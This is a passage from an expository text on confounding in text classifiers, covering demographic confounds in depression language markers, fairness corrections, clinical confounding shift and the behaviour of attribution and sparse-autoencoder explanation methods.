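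Landeiro and Culotta measured how errors in recorded gender affect predictions by deliberately changing the records of some of their Twitter users. When gender was less strongly linked to city in the test data than in the training data, controlling for gender with correct records raised the score from 0.78 to 0.82. The improvement shrank as they added errors.

### Controlling for too much

Controlling for an accurately measured covariate can also do harm if the covariate is a mediator. Suppose that 10% of younger women and 60% of older women are married, and that 50% of married women and 5% of unmarried women write "husband", regardless of age. Then 9.5% of the younger women and 32% of the older women write it, and the word has a weight of 1.50 towards "older". Adding marital status to the model reduces that weight to zero.

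Both numbers are correct, but the zero doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how women's writing changes with age, because marital status is one of the things that change with age. Training an adversary to hide marital status would have the same effect, but it would be harder to notice because the results would include no weight for marital status.

Landeiro and Culotta use "over-adjustment" for a different problem, which they found when predicting whether Yelp reviews were favourable. They controlled for the reviewer's gender and for whether the business served food. Controlling for the type of business improved the score by up to 20% when its link to the label shifted, but controlling for gender made predictions slightly worse than no adjustment.

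Their explanation is that women and men wrote very similar reviews. A classifier trained to predict the reviewer's gender scored only 0.64. If the words barely predict gender, the omitted-variable bias is small even when gender is strongly linked to the label, so there is little to correct. The added feature can still mislead the model, because it correlates with the label in the training data but then stops being useful. Checking how well the text predicts a confound is therefore useful both when looking for confounds and before adjusting for one.

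### What an adversary leaves behind

An encoding can still contain information about gender even when an adversary can no longer predict gender from it, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained neural classifiers on tweets, along with adversaries trained to predict characteristics of the writers from the encodings. By the end of training, the adversaries did no better than chance. But new classifiers trained on the frozen encodings predicted the characteristics well above chance. The encoder had learned to block prediction by the particular adversary it was trained with, which had to keep adapting as the encodings changed.

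A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) re-examined the result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the new classifiers generalised poorly to other samples, even of the same kind of data. The classifiers seemed to have learned patterns specific to the original sample rather than lasting traces of the writers' characteristics.

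The re-examination weakens the claim that such traces would influence decisions about new people, but an adversary's failure is still not a reliable test. Anyone using an adversary should train several fresh classifiers on the finished encodings and test them on data from a separate sample. Readers of a word list have another reason for caution, because the data behind the list also contains patterns peculiar to one sample.

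### Gendered words after fairness corrections

Research on algorithmic fairness has its own methods for reducing the influence of gender. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng et al., 2021) tested how these methods affect gendered language. The researchers removed names, titles and pronouns from 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, then trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation.

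They also trained a model to tell women's biographies from men's, balancing the genders within each occupation so that it could not rely on occupation. It was right 68% of the time. Its scores measure how feminine a biography's wording is by the standards of this collection. Among the women in each occupation, they then checked whether those with more feminine wording got higher or lower scores for their own occupation. In occupations with few women, such as surgeon, women with more masculine wording tended to get higher scores.

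The table shows how closely this pattern followed the share of women in each occupation. A value of 1 would mean that the more women an occupation has, the more its classifier favours feminine wording. The columns marked "unrelated words" give results for the same test with a gender model that uses only words without a clear link to the occupation among both women and men.

| Correction | Word counts, all words | Word counts, unrelated words | Word vectors, all words | Word vectors, unrelated words |
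|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different decision thresholds for women and men | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting to balance gender in each occupation | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Separate classifiers for women and men | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Adversary | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Different thresholds made the classifier equally likely to recognise women and men in an occupation, which is a common definition of fairness. But the thresholds are applied after training and don't change the weights, so the values in the top row are the same as with no correction. In classifiers for the most unbalanced occupations, some gendered words, including "mom", "wife" and "husband", still had large weights.

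Reweighting, a form of balancing, hardly changed the result for word counts that included all words. Ordinary job vocabulary may be part of the reason. "Computer" is slightly more typical of men's biographies, but it is also a legitimate cue for recognising software engineers. The lower values for unrelated words suggest that such vocabulary accounts for a good part of the pattern. For BERT, which the researchers tested without an adversary, the values fell from about 0.47 to roughly zero.

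For the other classifiers, most corrections left some of the pattern in place. The adversary reduced it most, but produced a larger gap between women and men in the share of biographies correctly recognised than most other methods did. Cheng and Mackey show that a classifier can pass a fairness test while its weights still reflect gendered language, and that the reverse can also happen.

### Clinical notes from different hospitals

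Confounding shift is a practical problem in medicine, where researchers often combine records from several places. If one hospital has more patients who misuse drugs, a classifier may treat that hospital's abbreviations as signs of drug misuse. It will then make mistakes if the hospital starts to see different patients.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of training neural classifiers under such shifts, using three tasks. The first was to detect drug misuse in 4,405 notes from two institutions. The second was to predict from 16,282 patients' notes whether the patients would die in hospital, where the confound was how they had been admitted. The third was to detect hate speech in 51,847 texts, some from a white supremacist forum and some written artificially. In the training data, the label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the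 main test reversed this ratio.

The table gives the accuracy for whichever group of texts the classifier handled worst.

| Method | Drug misuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Deleting texts to balance the sources | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Repeating texts to balance the sources | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Adversary | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
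| Adversary that takes the label into account | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Weight masking | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Sheng and colleagues developed weight masking in 2025 for dementia transcripts. The method trains one copy of a network to predict the label and another to predict the confound, then zeroes the network weights that changed most in both. In these tests, weight masking did little better than no correction, and neither adversary helped consistently.

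Simple balancing worked best overall, even though deleting texts at this ratio leaves only about 40% of them. Deleting texts did badly on Landeiro and Culotta's film reviews, but horror films were rare there, so much less data survived. Networks pretrained on other texts may also need fewer examples than a logistic regression trained from scratch.

Based on earlier work, Tan and colleagues also recommend trying Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment. Their main comparison doesn't include it, so the comparison doesn't show whether balancing is better than adding the confound to the model.

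Accuracy on data like the training data predicted accuracy after a shift poorly. The size of the shift predicted it much better, explaining between 86% and 97% of the variation in the worst group's accuracy. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest testing a classifier on several artificial samples with different links between source and label before using it. Their experiments cover only confounds with two values. They regard continuous confounds, such as how heavily someone smokes, as an open problem for neural classifiers. Confounds with hundreds of rare categories, such as uncommon illnesses, quickly leave too few texts to balance.

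## Age, gender and race in language markers of mental illness

People with depression use "I", "me" and "my" slightly more often than other people do. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people, including many unpublished results, and found an overall correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). They describe these pronouns as a marker of depression that appears useful "across demographic lines". A review of reviews, *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, still lists first-person language as the most consistent finding about how people with depression talk and write.

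Age and gender are obvious potential confounds. *The Role of Personality, Age and Gender in Tweeting about Mental Illnesses* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that 8–10% of women and 3–5% of men have depression in a given year. Women and younger people also write "I" and "me" more, at least on Facebook. In one set of chats with young people, *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that those who wrote "I" more often were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms, and that female users wrote it more than male users.

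Edwards and Holtzman found that the correlation did not depend on gender. That is evidence against an interaction, but gender could still inflate the correlation in a sample that mixes women and men.

In the general population, though, gender can't explain much of the correlation between "I" and depression. If 9% of women and 4% of men are depressed, gender's correlation with depression is only about 0.10. A correlation between "I" and depression that came entirely from gender would equal 0.10 times gender's correlation with "I", so it could never reach 0.13. If gender's correlation with "I" were 0.2, the result would be 0.02.

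But researchers seldom study a cross-section of the population. Suppose they compare equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, and women make up 80% of the depressed group and 50% of the healthy group. Gender then has a correlation of about 0.31 with depression and contributes 0.06, nearly half of the published figure.

### Depression and PTSD on Twitter

In 2015, CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, held a competition to detect depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from tweets. To choose the users, Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (*CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*, 2015) searched for people who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with either condition, and an annotator removed jokes and quotations. They then deleted the tweet that mentioned the diagnosis and kept up to 3,000 of each person's most recent tweets.

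Coppersmith and colleagues matched each person with depression or PTSD to a control, a random Twitter user of the same gender and the closest available age. The training set had 327 people with depression and 246 with PTSD, and the test set had 150 of each. With the controls, the data covered 1,746 people. Three outside teams and the organisers submitted systems, and all beat chance except one that guessed at random on purpose. The best system came from the University of Maryland and relied on groups of related words. Coppersmith and colleagues considered none of the tasks solved. They also warned that false alarms would be 7 to 15 times as frequent in the general population, where most people have neither condition.

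Because of the matching, the systems could not detect depression simply by recognising young people or women. But the organisers estimated age and gender from each person's tweets, and errors in those estimates leave some confounding in place, just as errors in guessing gender from first names do.

Mental illness may also affect estimates of age and gender made from a person's writing. Suppose the program treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of a young woman. A 40-year-old man whose depression makes him write "I" more often may then have a young woman as his control, and she probably writes "I" often too. The comparison would then understate how much depression affects the use of "I".

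The organisers matched each group to its own controls, but they did not match the depressed users to the users with PTSD. A system could therefore still use age to tell depression from PTSD, and age alone was nearly enough to do so.

### Age, gender and personality on their own

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues studied 483 people with depression, 370 with PTSD and 1,104 controls. The groups had been found on Twitter in much the same way but not matched. The team used models trained mostly on Facebook posts to estimate each person's age, gender and five personality traits from their tweets, then tested how well these few estimates separated the groups. The table gives the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

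| Features | Depression or control | PTSD or control | Depression or PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gender | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Age and gender | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Five personality traits | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Age, gender and personality | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 12,677 words and phrases | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Age and gender hardly distinguish depressed people from controls, so they can account for only a small part of how well words and phrases separate the two groups. In distinguishing depression from PTSD, however, estimated age alone scores 0.80, and adding more than twelve thousand words and phrases raises the score by only 0.01. In slides about the study, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues note that "almost nothing" remains of the difference in wording between the two conditions after they control for age and gender. A guide to the language of PTSD based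 on that classifier's weights would mostly describe older Twitter users.

The age difference is plausible, since a US survey that the researchers cite found PTSD to be most common between the ages of 49 and 59. But they estimated age from many of the words people wrote, so people with PTSD would also get higher age estimates if they merely write in a way that sounds older.

To find words linked to each condition, the researchers fitted one regression per word or phrase with age and gender as covariates, as in the large Facebook study of personality. The words and phrases that most distinguished depressed people from controls included "I", "I am", "I have" and "myself", as well as "depressed", "crying", "suicide", "meds" and "therapy". People may use some of these, such as "meds", because they have been diagnosed, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues recommend separating what people wrote before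 their diagnosis from what they wrote afterwards.

"I was", "I had" and "I am" also marked PTSD. An earlier Twitter study of PTSD had reported differences in other pronouns without mentioning "I". Age may be the reason, because people with PTSD were older than the controls and older people write "I" less, so a raw comparison could hide a real difference. Age had the opposite effect on the personality scores, where it exaggerated a difference. People with PTSD initially scored as more conscientious, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, because conscientiousness tends to increase with age.

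Personality is a harder problem. The score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, alone distinguished depressed people from controls at 0.73. The researchers suspect that personality also affects who announces a diagnosis in public, in which case the labels have personality confounds "baked into them". The depressed group would then be people who are both depressed and inclined to tweet about it, while some of the controls would be depressed people who don't mention it publicly. Controlling for age and gender does not remove this confound, and "I" is the kind of word it could affect.

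### Depression or general distress

If "I" marks PTSD as well as depression, it may be a sign of distress in general. Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues examined this in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019), a preregistered analysis of data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the United States and Germany. The correlation between depression and first-person singular pronouns was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13) and was similar for women and men. It appeared for "I" and "me" but not for "my", and it was absent when people talked about something impersonal, such as when describing a picture.

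The laboratories had also measured negative emotionality. *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* (Blue, 2018), a University of Arizona article, defines this as a tendency to become upset easily, whether sad, anxious, tense or angry. Tackman and colleagues found that the link between depression and "I" shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, but the link between negative emotionality and "I" did not when they controlled for depression. They conclude that "I" is better understood as a marker of proneness to distress than of depression specifically.

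Correlations from another research synthesis show how this can happen. *Notes from the Underground*, by Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues, reports that the use of "I" correlates at 0.10 with depression and at 0.15 with neuroticism, a trait close to negative emotionality. If depression and neuroticism correlate at 0.6 with each other, a regression that predicts the use of "I" from both gives depression a weight of (0.10 − 0.15 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.02 and neuroticism a weight of 0.14.

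The meaning of the 0.02 depends on what negative emotionality is. It could be a lasting temperament that people have long before they fall ill and that makes them more likely both to become depressed and to talk about themselves. In that case it is a confound, and the adjusted figure correctly indicates that depression itself adds little to a person's use of "I".

But feeling bad is also a large part of being depressed. If negative emotion is part of the illness, or a mediator through which the illness affects speech, then holding it fixed removes much of what the researcher wanted to measure. Similarly, flu makes people shiver, even though people with flu may shiver no more than others with the same temperature. An estimate adjusted for negative emotion compares depressed people with others who are equally distressed, such as people with an anxiety disorder. It shows whether saying "I" more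 is specific to depression, and it can be near zero even if depression does make people say "I" more.

The three correlations (0.10, 0.15 and 0.6) do not show which account is right. They would also arise if both questionnaires measured only general distress and the neuroticism questionnaire measured it more closely. Correlations with distress of 0.95 for neuroticism and 0.63 for depression would be enough. The weight of 0.02 would then reflect only which questionnaire measured distress better.

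A university that wants to find distressed students doesn't need to tell depression from anxiety. It can use the raw association, because a student with severe anxiety needs help too. A clinic that wants to tell the two apart needs a marker that differs between them, and the evidence on such markers conflicts. *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns* (Stade, Ungar and colleagues, 2023) found that in clinical interviews "I" was associated with depression, while anxiety was associated with a wide range of negative emotion words. *From the p-Factor to Cognitive Content* found that "I" indicated general distress and was linked to anxiety in particular.

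Stressful events that happen before the depression starts are more clearly a confound, since a divorce, for example, can both contribute to depression and give people more to say about their own lives. *Linguistic Self-Focus, Depression, and Life Stress in Adolescents* (DeLap, Chang and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews about life stress with 241 adolescents. Those who used "I" more had been through more stress and reported more symptoms of depression, although interviewers did not rate them as more depressed. The links with "I" were no longer statistically significant in most further tests, including those that controlled for stress. This is only weak evidence that stress explains the link, because a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about two times in three.

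### Sad memories and happy ones

The topic of a text also matters, and depressed people may choose sadder topics. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) removed that choice in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*. They randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, with suitable music playing.

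The correlation between depressive symptoms and first-person singular pronouns was 0.15 among those who wrote about a sad experience and −0.05 among those who wrote about a happy one. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.037). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, likewise found more first-person pronouns among depressed students when they recalled negative memories.

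This is an interaction between depression and topic. A model trained on both sets of stories, with one weight for "I", would give a link of roughly 0.05, which is not accurate for either set. The sad stories also contained more of these pronouns overall (10.5% of words, against 8.3% in the happy ones). If depressed people post more often about sad events, they will write "I" more on social media even if they write about any given event the same way other people do. As with genre in the blogs, whether to hold the topic fixed depends on the research question.

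Results also vary with how people record their thoughts. In *Fabla*, a study of daily diaries, first-person pronouns had a correlation of 0.31 with depression when 73 people spoke their entries, but no significant correlation when people typed them. None of the study's results for depression remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the 0.31 is not good evidence that speech is a better source.

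### Black and White Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White Americans in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. Earlier research had paid much more attention to age, gender and emotion than to race. They recruited people who agreed to share their Facebook posts and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on the severity of depression. Matching the two groups on age and gender left 868 people, half Black and half White. About three quarters were women.

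In the whole sample, more severely depressed people used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as in earlier studies. But when the researchers let the link differ by race, it appeared only among White participants. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, and equally often whether or not they were depressed. Their use of "I" varied about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the missing link.

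A weight pooled across racial groups would hide this difference between them. Suppose that each standard deviation increase in depression goes with a 0.2 standard deviation increase in the use of "I" among White people and no increase among Black people. A sample with equal numbers of each gives a pooled figure of 0.1, which is wrong for both groups. A sample that is 90% White gives 0.18, which looks like a finding about people in general. Adding race as a covariate changes neither number. In a screening program, a single weight for everyone would raise the scores of Black users who have no symptoms, since they use "I" more, and would not raise scores further for Black users who are severely ill.

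As with pronouns, the link to depression differed by race for five of the 23 groups of negative words that were linked to depression in the whole sample. These five, which included words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were linked to depression only among White participants. Rai and colleagues also trained separate models to predict depression from the posts of each racial group, using similar amounts of text. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual severity.

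| Training data | Words and topics, White test set | Words and topics, Black test set | BERT, White test set | BERT, Black test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Training models on Black people's posts did not help at all, which suggests that the earlier models' reliance on White people's posts was not the only problem. The models trained on Black participants did slightly better on White ones, although a difference that small could be chance. Depression seems to leave fewer of these signs in Black participants' Facebook posts, at least of the kinds that such models can learn from a few hundred people.

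Rai and colleagues suggest that Black Americans may think about the self differently, or that depression may show in features the study did not measure, such as tone of voice. Rai told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media, and that models may need more data to learn the patterns. If stigma is the reason, "I" might still be a marker of depression in private conversation.

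The paper says that matching ruled out other variables as explanations, but the researchers matched only on age and gender. The groups may still have differed in income, education or what they used Facebook for, and any of these could explain a difference that appears to be about race.

The significant interaction is good evidence that the link between "I" and depression is weaker among Black participants, but it does not show that the link is zero. With 434 people, a study would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.10 about 45% of the time.

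Rai and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found no link between depression and first-person pronouns among people of colour, although the study counted "we" together with "I". Nobody seems to have published a direct replication since. Tuck and colleagues' study included only 46 Black students, far too few for a useful comparison.

First-person singular words also don't carry over easily to other languages as a marker of mental illness. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a study of Turkish teenagers completing sentences, found no link between these words and symptoms. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found none among Korean patients with bipolar disorder. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear, so counting pronouns may be a poor way to measure how much they talk about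 themselves. In these cases, the feature may differ in what it measures as well as in its weight.

### Which claims about "I" hold up

The evidence suggests that English speakers with more symptoms of depression use "I" and "me" slightly more often on average, mainly when they talk about personal or painful matters. Differences in age and gender do not appear to explain this link, which is about as strong in women as in men. It is safer to call this pronoun use a sign of distress than of depression. In the United States, the link is well supported only for White people, and the best available evidence suggests that it does not hold for Black people on Facebook.

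How often a person says "I" is still not useful for judging whether that person has depression. About 6.6% of American adults have depression in a given year. If depression and the use of "I" both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.10, then among the tenth of adults who say "I" most, about 9% have depression.

Whether depression makes people say "I" more is still an open question, because temperament or a stressful year could cause both. The idea that people could improve their mood by saying "I" less has even less support, because none of these studies changed how people used the word to see whether they felt better.

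## Explanations of neural text classifiers

BERT has more than a hundred million weights, and none of them alone shows how much a word contributes to a label. The model turns each word into a list of numbers and combines these lists over many layers, so a word's influence depends on the words around it. Researchers therefore calculate an attribution for each word in each text.

### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

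A gradient score is the rate at which the model's output changes when a word's input changes slightly. In a linear model, this rate is the word's weight. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, moves in small steps from a neutral input, such as a blank text, to the real input and adds up the changes in output due to each word.

LIME deletes words from the text at random, records the model's output for each shortened version, and fits a linear model to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. The linear model's weights are the attributions.

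Shapley values average over every order of revealing the words. Even a short text has too many orders to try, so programs such as SHAP approximate the average.

Suppose a model gives a review a score of 2 if it contains "good" without "not", −2 if it contains both words, and 0 otherwise. As a formula, the score is 2 × good − 4 × good × not. The table shows the attributions for the review "not good".

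| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −4 | −2 |
| LIME, counting all versions equally | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −2 | 0 |

In a review that consists only of "good", all three methods give the word an attribution of 2. Averaging the attributions over a collection again produces a word list, but a word that raises the score in some texts and lowers it in others can end up near zero.

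### Which methods credit a suppressor

Attributions are harder to interpret when the model is nonlinear, but some are misleading even when it is linear. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the attributions for a task with two features. The first feature is the label, coded as 1 or −1, plus noise. The second, a suppressor, contains only noise, which correlates with the noise in the first.

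If the two noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best classifier's score is 0.70*x*₁ − 0.71*x*₂. For an input with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, the formulas give the gradient and Shapley values in the table. The activation pattern values are each feature's covariance with the score, divided by the score's variance.

| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
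| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley values, observational | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Activation pattern | 1.42 | 0 |

LIME's attributions are proportional to the gradient here, so they also assign importance to the suppressor. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same attributions as the interventional Shapley values.

The observational Shapley values account for the correlation between the features, but they still assign the suppressor a nonzero value. Revealing the suppressor first leaves the expected output at zero, because the suppressor contains no information about the label. Revealing it second lowers the expected output from 0.95 to 0.69, because it indicates that part of the first feature is noise. The suppressor's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.13.

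Another common kind of explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. Here, the smallest change that brings the input to the decision boundary lowers the first feature by 0.49 and raises the suppressor by 0.49. A reader could easily conclude that the two features are equally related to the label.

The methods that give the suppressor zero, such as the activation pattern, all use information about how the features vary together in the data. Observational Shapley values also use this information, but they give the suppressor a nonzero value.

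*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a larger test, with 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 small images each and a design that followed Haufe and colleagues' simulation. Each method's score was how reliably it ranked pixels with the signal above pixels without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME scored only about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1.

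All the classifiers were linear, so model complexity cannot explain the low scores. However, two of the most successful methods, which extend activation patterns to neural networks, produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole collection. These maps mostly described the data, which makes them less useful for explaining a particular decision by the classifier.

### Sentences with known answers

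A similar test on text requires sentences whose informative words are already known. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) provides such sentences, adapted from Wikipedia plot summaries of popular books. Each of the 1,610 sentences chosen has a male, a female and a non-binary version, which differ only in gendered words and in the verb forms that go with "they". A classifier has to identify which version it is given. All the other words are equally common in the three versions, so an explanation method that reflects the data accurately should assign them no importance.

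There are two sets of sentences. In the first, every gendered word changes between versions, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" has a male version with "He", "his" and "Uncle". In the second, only the words that refer to the subject change, so "Aunt" stays in all three versions. The second set is harder because the model must identify which gendered words refer to the subject.

The researchers varied how many of BERT's layers they trained on these sentences. Its embedding layer holds the list of numbers for each word, its attention layers combine information from different words, and its classification layer produces the label. They also trained a small model with one attention layer from scratch, so it could not have picked up associations from other texts.

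| Model | Layers trained on the sentences | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, only subject words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT | Classification | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT | Classification, new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT | Classification, adjusted embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT | Classification, adjusted embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |
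| Small model | All | 99.5% | 85.1% |

They then applied eight attribution methods to each model and measured the share of the total attribution that fell on the changed words. If a method gives "she" 90% of the attribution and "her" none, it still scores 0.9. This is reasonable, because a model may need only one of the two words.

Most methods scored below 0.25 on the set with only subject words changed, but often above 0.25 on the other set. Part of this difference is due to the number of changed words. In the sentence about the aunt, random attributions would average 3/7 (0.43) if all three gendered words change, but 2/7 (0.29) if only "she" and "her" do. Integrated gradients was the best method for every version of BERT. LIME and a fast approximation of Shapley values did comparatively well.

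None of the methods scored higher than a baseline, the covariance between each word and the label. This covariance is close to an activation pattern, but it uses the true label instead of the model's output. It therefore does not depend on the model, and it gives a word the same score in every sentence.

The comparison between training depths is still informative, although BERT dates from 2018 and the scores are mainly of historical interest. On the set with all gendered words changed, the four trained versions of BERT had almost the same accuracy, but more of the attribution fell on the right words when the researchers replaced or adjusted the embeddings than when they trained only the classification layer.

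### Associations from pre-training

The researchers conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender associations from its original training texts, and that these influence the attributions. For example, if "kitchen" occurred more often near "she" than "he" in those texts, BERT could treat it as a sign of a female sentence, even though it is equally common in all three versions here. Almost all the methods also did better on the small model, which had no earlier training.

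This explanation is plausible, but the small model is also much simpler than BERT, and attribution methods may work better on simple models regardless of how they were trained. Training a model with BERT's full architecture from scratch on the same sentences would help distinguish between the two explanations.

On the first set, the version of BERT with the most trained layers had less accurate attributions than the versions in which only the embeddings and the classification layer had changed. This may not be evidence against the explanation, because that version was trained with a much smaller step size, 0.000005, compared with 0.01 for the version with adjusted embeddings and fixed attention layers. Its embeddings may therefore have stayed closer to the originals.

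Some of the misplaced attribution is unrelated to stereotypes. In one example sentence, several methods attributed importance to the full stop. The benchmark's score penalizes attribution to a full stop and to "kitchen" equally, so a low score alone is not evidence of gender bias. Comparing attribution to stereotyped words with attribution to neutral words would be a more direct test.

A more basic objection is that the benchmark penalises a method for highlighting "kitchen" even if BERT does use the word, in which case the method describes the model correctly. The covariance baseline would get the same high score however biased the model was. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that being true to the data is only one goal of an explanation. They add that developers who see a suspicious word highlighted cannot tell whether the highlighting reflects a real bias in the model or some other artefact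 of the data.

Editing the text can at least show whether the model uses a highlighted word. If replacing "kitchen" with "room" changes the output, the model uses "kitchen". In this benchmark the effect is probably small, because a model that relied on "kitchen" to choose the label would give all three versions of a sentence the same label and get two of them wrong. A model with 99.8% accuracy can rarely do this. In a less balanced collection, "kitchen" could correlate with the label, and high accuracy would not rule out that the model relied on it.

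### Local activation patterns

Gjølbye and colleagues call their method for non-linear models PatternLocal. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model around one input, as LIME does.
2. Use this linear model to score the training examples, giving more weight to those similar to the input.
3. Calculate how each feature varies with the score among these examples, as in an ordinary activation pattern.

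They illustrate it with two independent signals and a source of noise:

*x*₁ = signal 1 + noise
*x*₂ = signal 2 − noise
*x*₃ = noise

The label depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. Neither signal alone helps predict it, just as neither coin did in the two-coin example. The best classifier, (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃), removes the noise and multiplies the signals.

Suppose that, for one input, the signals are 1 and 2 and the noise is 1. The gradient is then 2 for *x*₁, 1 for *x*₂ and −1 for *x*₃, so *x*₃, which contains only noise, has a gradient of the same magnitude as *x*₂. If the noise has a variance of 1, the covariances of *x*₃ with the three features are 1, −1 and 1, and its covariance with the linear score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = 0. The resulting pattern is proportional to [2, 1, 0], which credits both signals but not the noise.

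This calculation uses the covariances of the whole collection. Among examples very similar to the input, the features hardly vary together, and the pattern again resembles the gradient. The result therefore depends heavily on how similar the examples must be. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the required similarity by comparing attributions with the known correct answers on separate data, which is impossible with ordinary texts.

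PatternLocal was tested only on images. On simulated images with simple shapes, it did better than LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods in the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and neighbouring pixels shared noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better.

Results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. One measure was how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance in the image. Counting all regions, this was 0.166 for PatternLocal, 0.171 for LIME and 0.101 for integrated gradients. Counting only the regions with the highest attributions, it was 0.102 for PatternLocal, 0.196 for LIME and 0.166 for integrated gradients. But even then, 83% of PatternLocal's attribution fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients.

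PatternLocal also needs features that mean the same thing in every example, such as a given position in aligned brain scans. Word counts meet this need, but most words are missing from most texts, so there may be few similar examples to learn from. Because the method measures how features vary with the output, it can assign importance to confounded words, as an ordinary activation pattern does.

### Punctuation as a sign of AI writing

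Many newer classifiers use the activations of a language model, which are the numbers it computes when processing a text. A logistic regression trained on activations is called a probe. It has one weight per activation, but a single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so the weights are hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from this list. A person or another language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it. Each weight in a probe trained on these features corresponds to a named feature, such as "references to female individuals".

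Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, one of which was to distinguish texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.82 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts in the collection were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts were more likely to end in a space. The probes used only the activations at the end of each text, where this difference was easiest to detect.

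How a text ends may depend on how it was collected and stored, so the feature is poor evidence of how ChatGPT writes. The ordinary probe had the same problem, since the confound was in the data and both methods could pick it up. When applied to 2.8 million words and word fragments from other sources, the probe responded most strongly to punctuation.

Sparse autoencoders make such a confound easier to notice because their features often come with descriptions, but the descriptions can be wrong. One feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, responded more to the English words than to the idea. It scored 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French.

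*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that helps with such checks. For each feature, the tool shows example texts and how the classifier's predictions vary with the feature. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. For instance, a user could enter the same sentence with and without a full stop.

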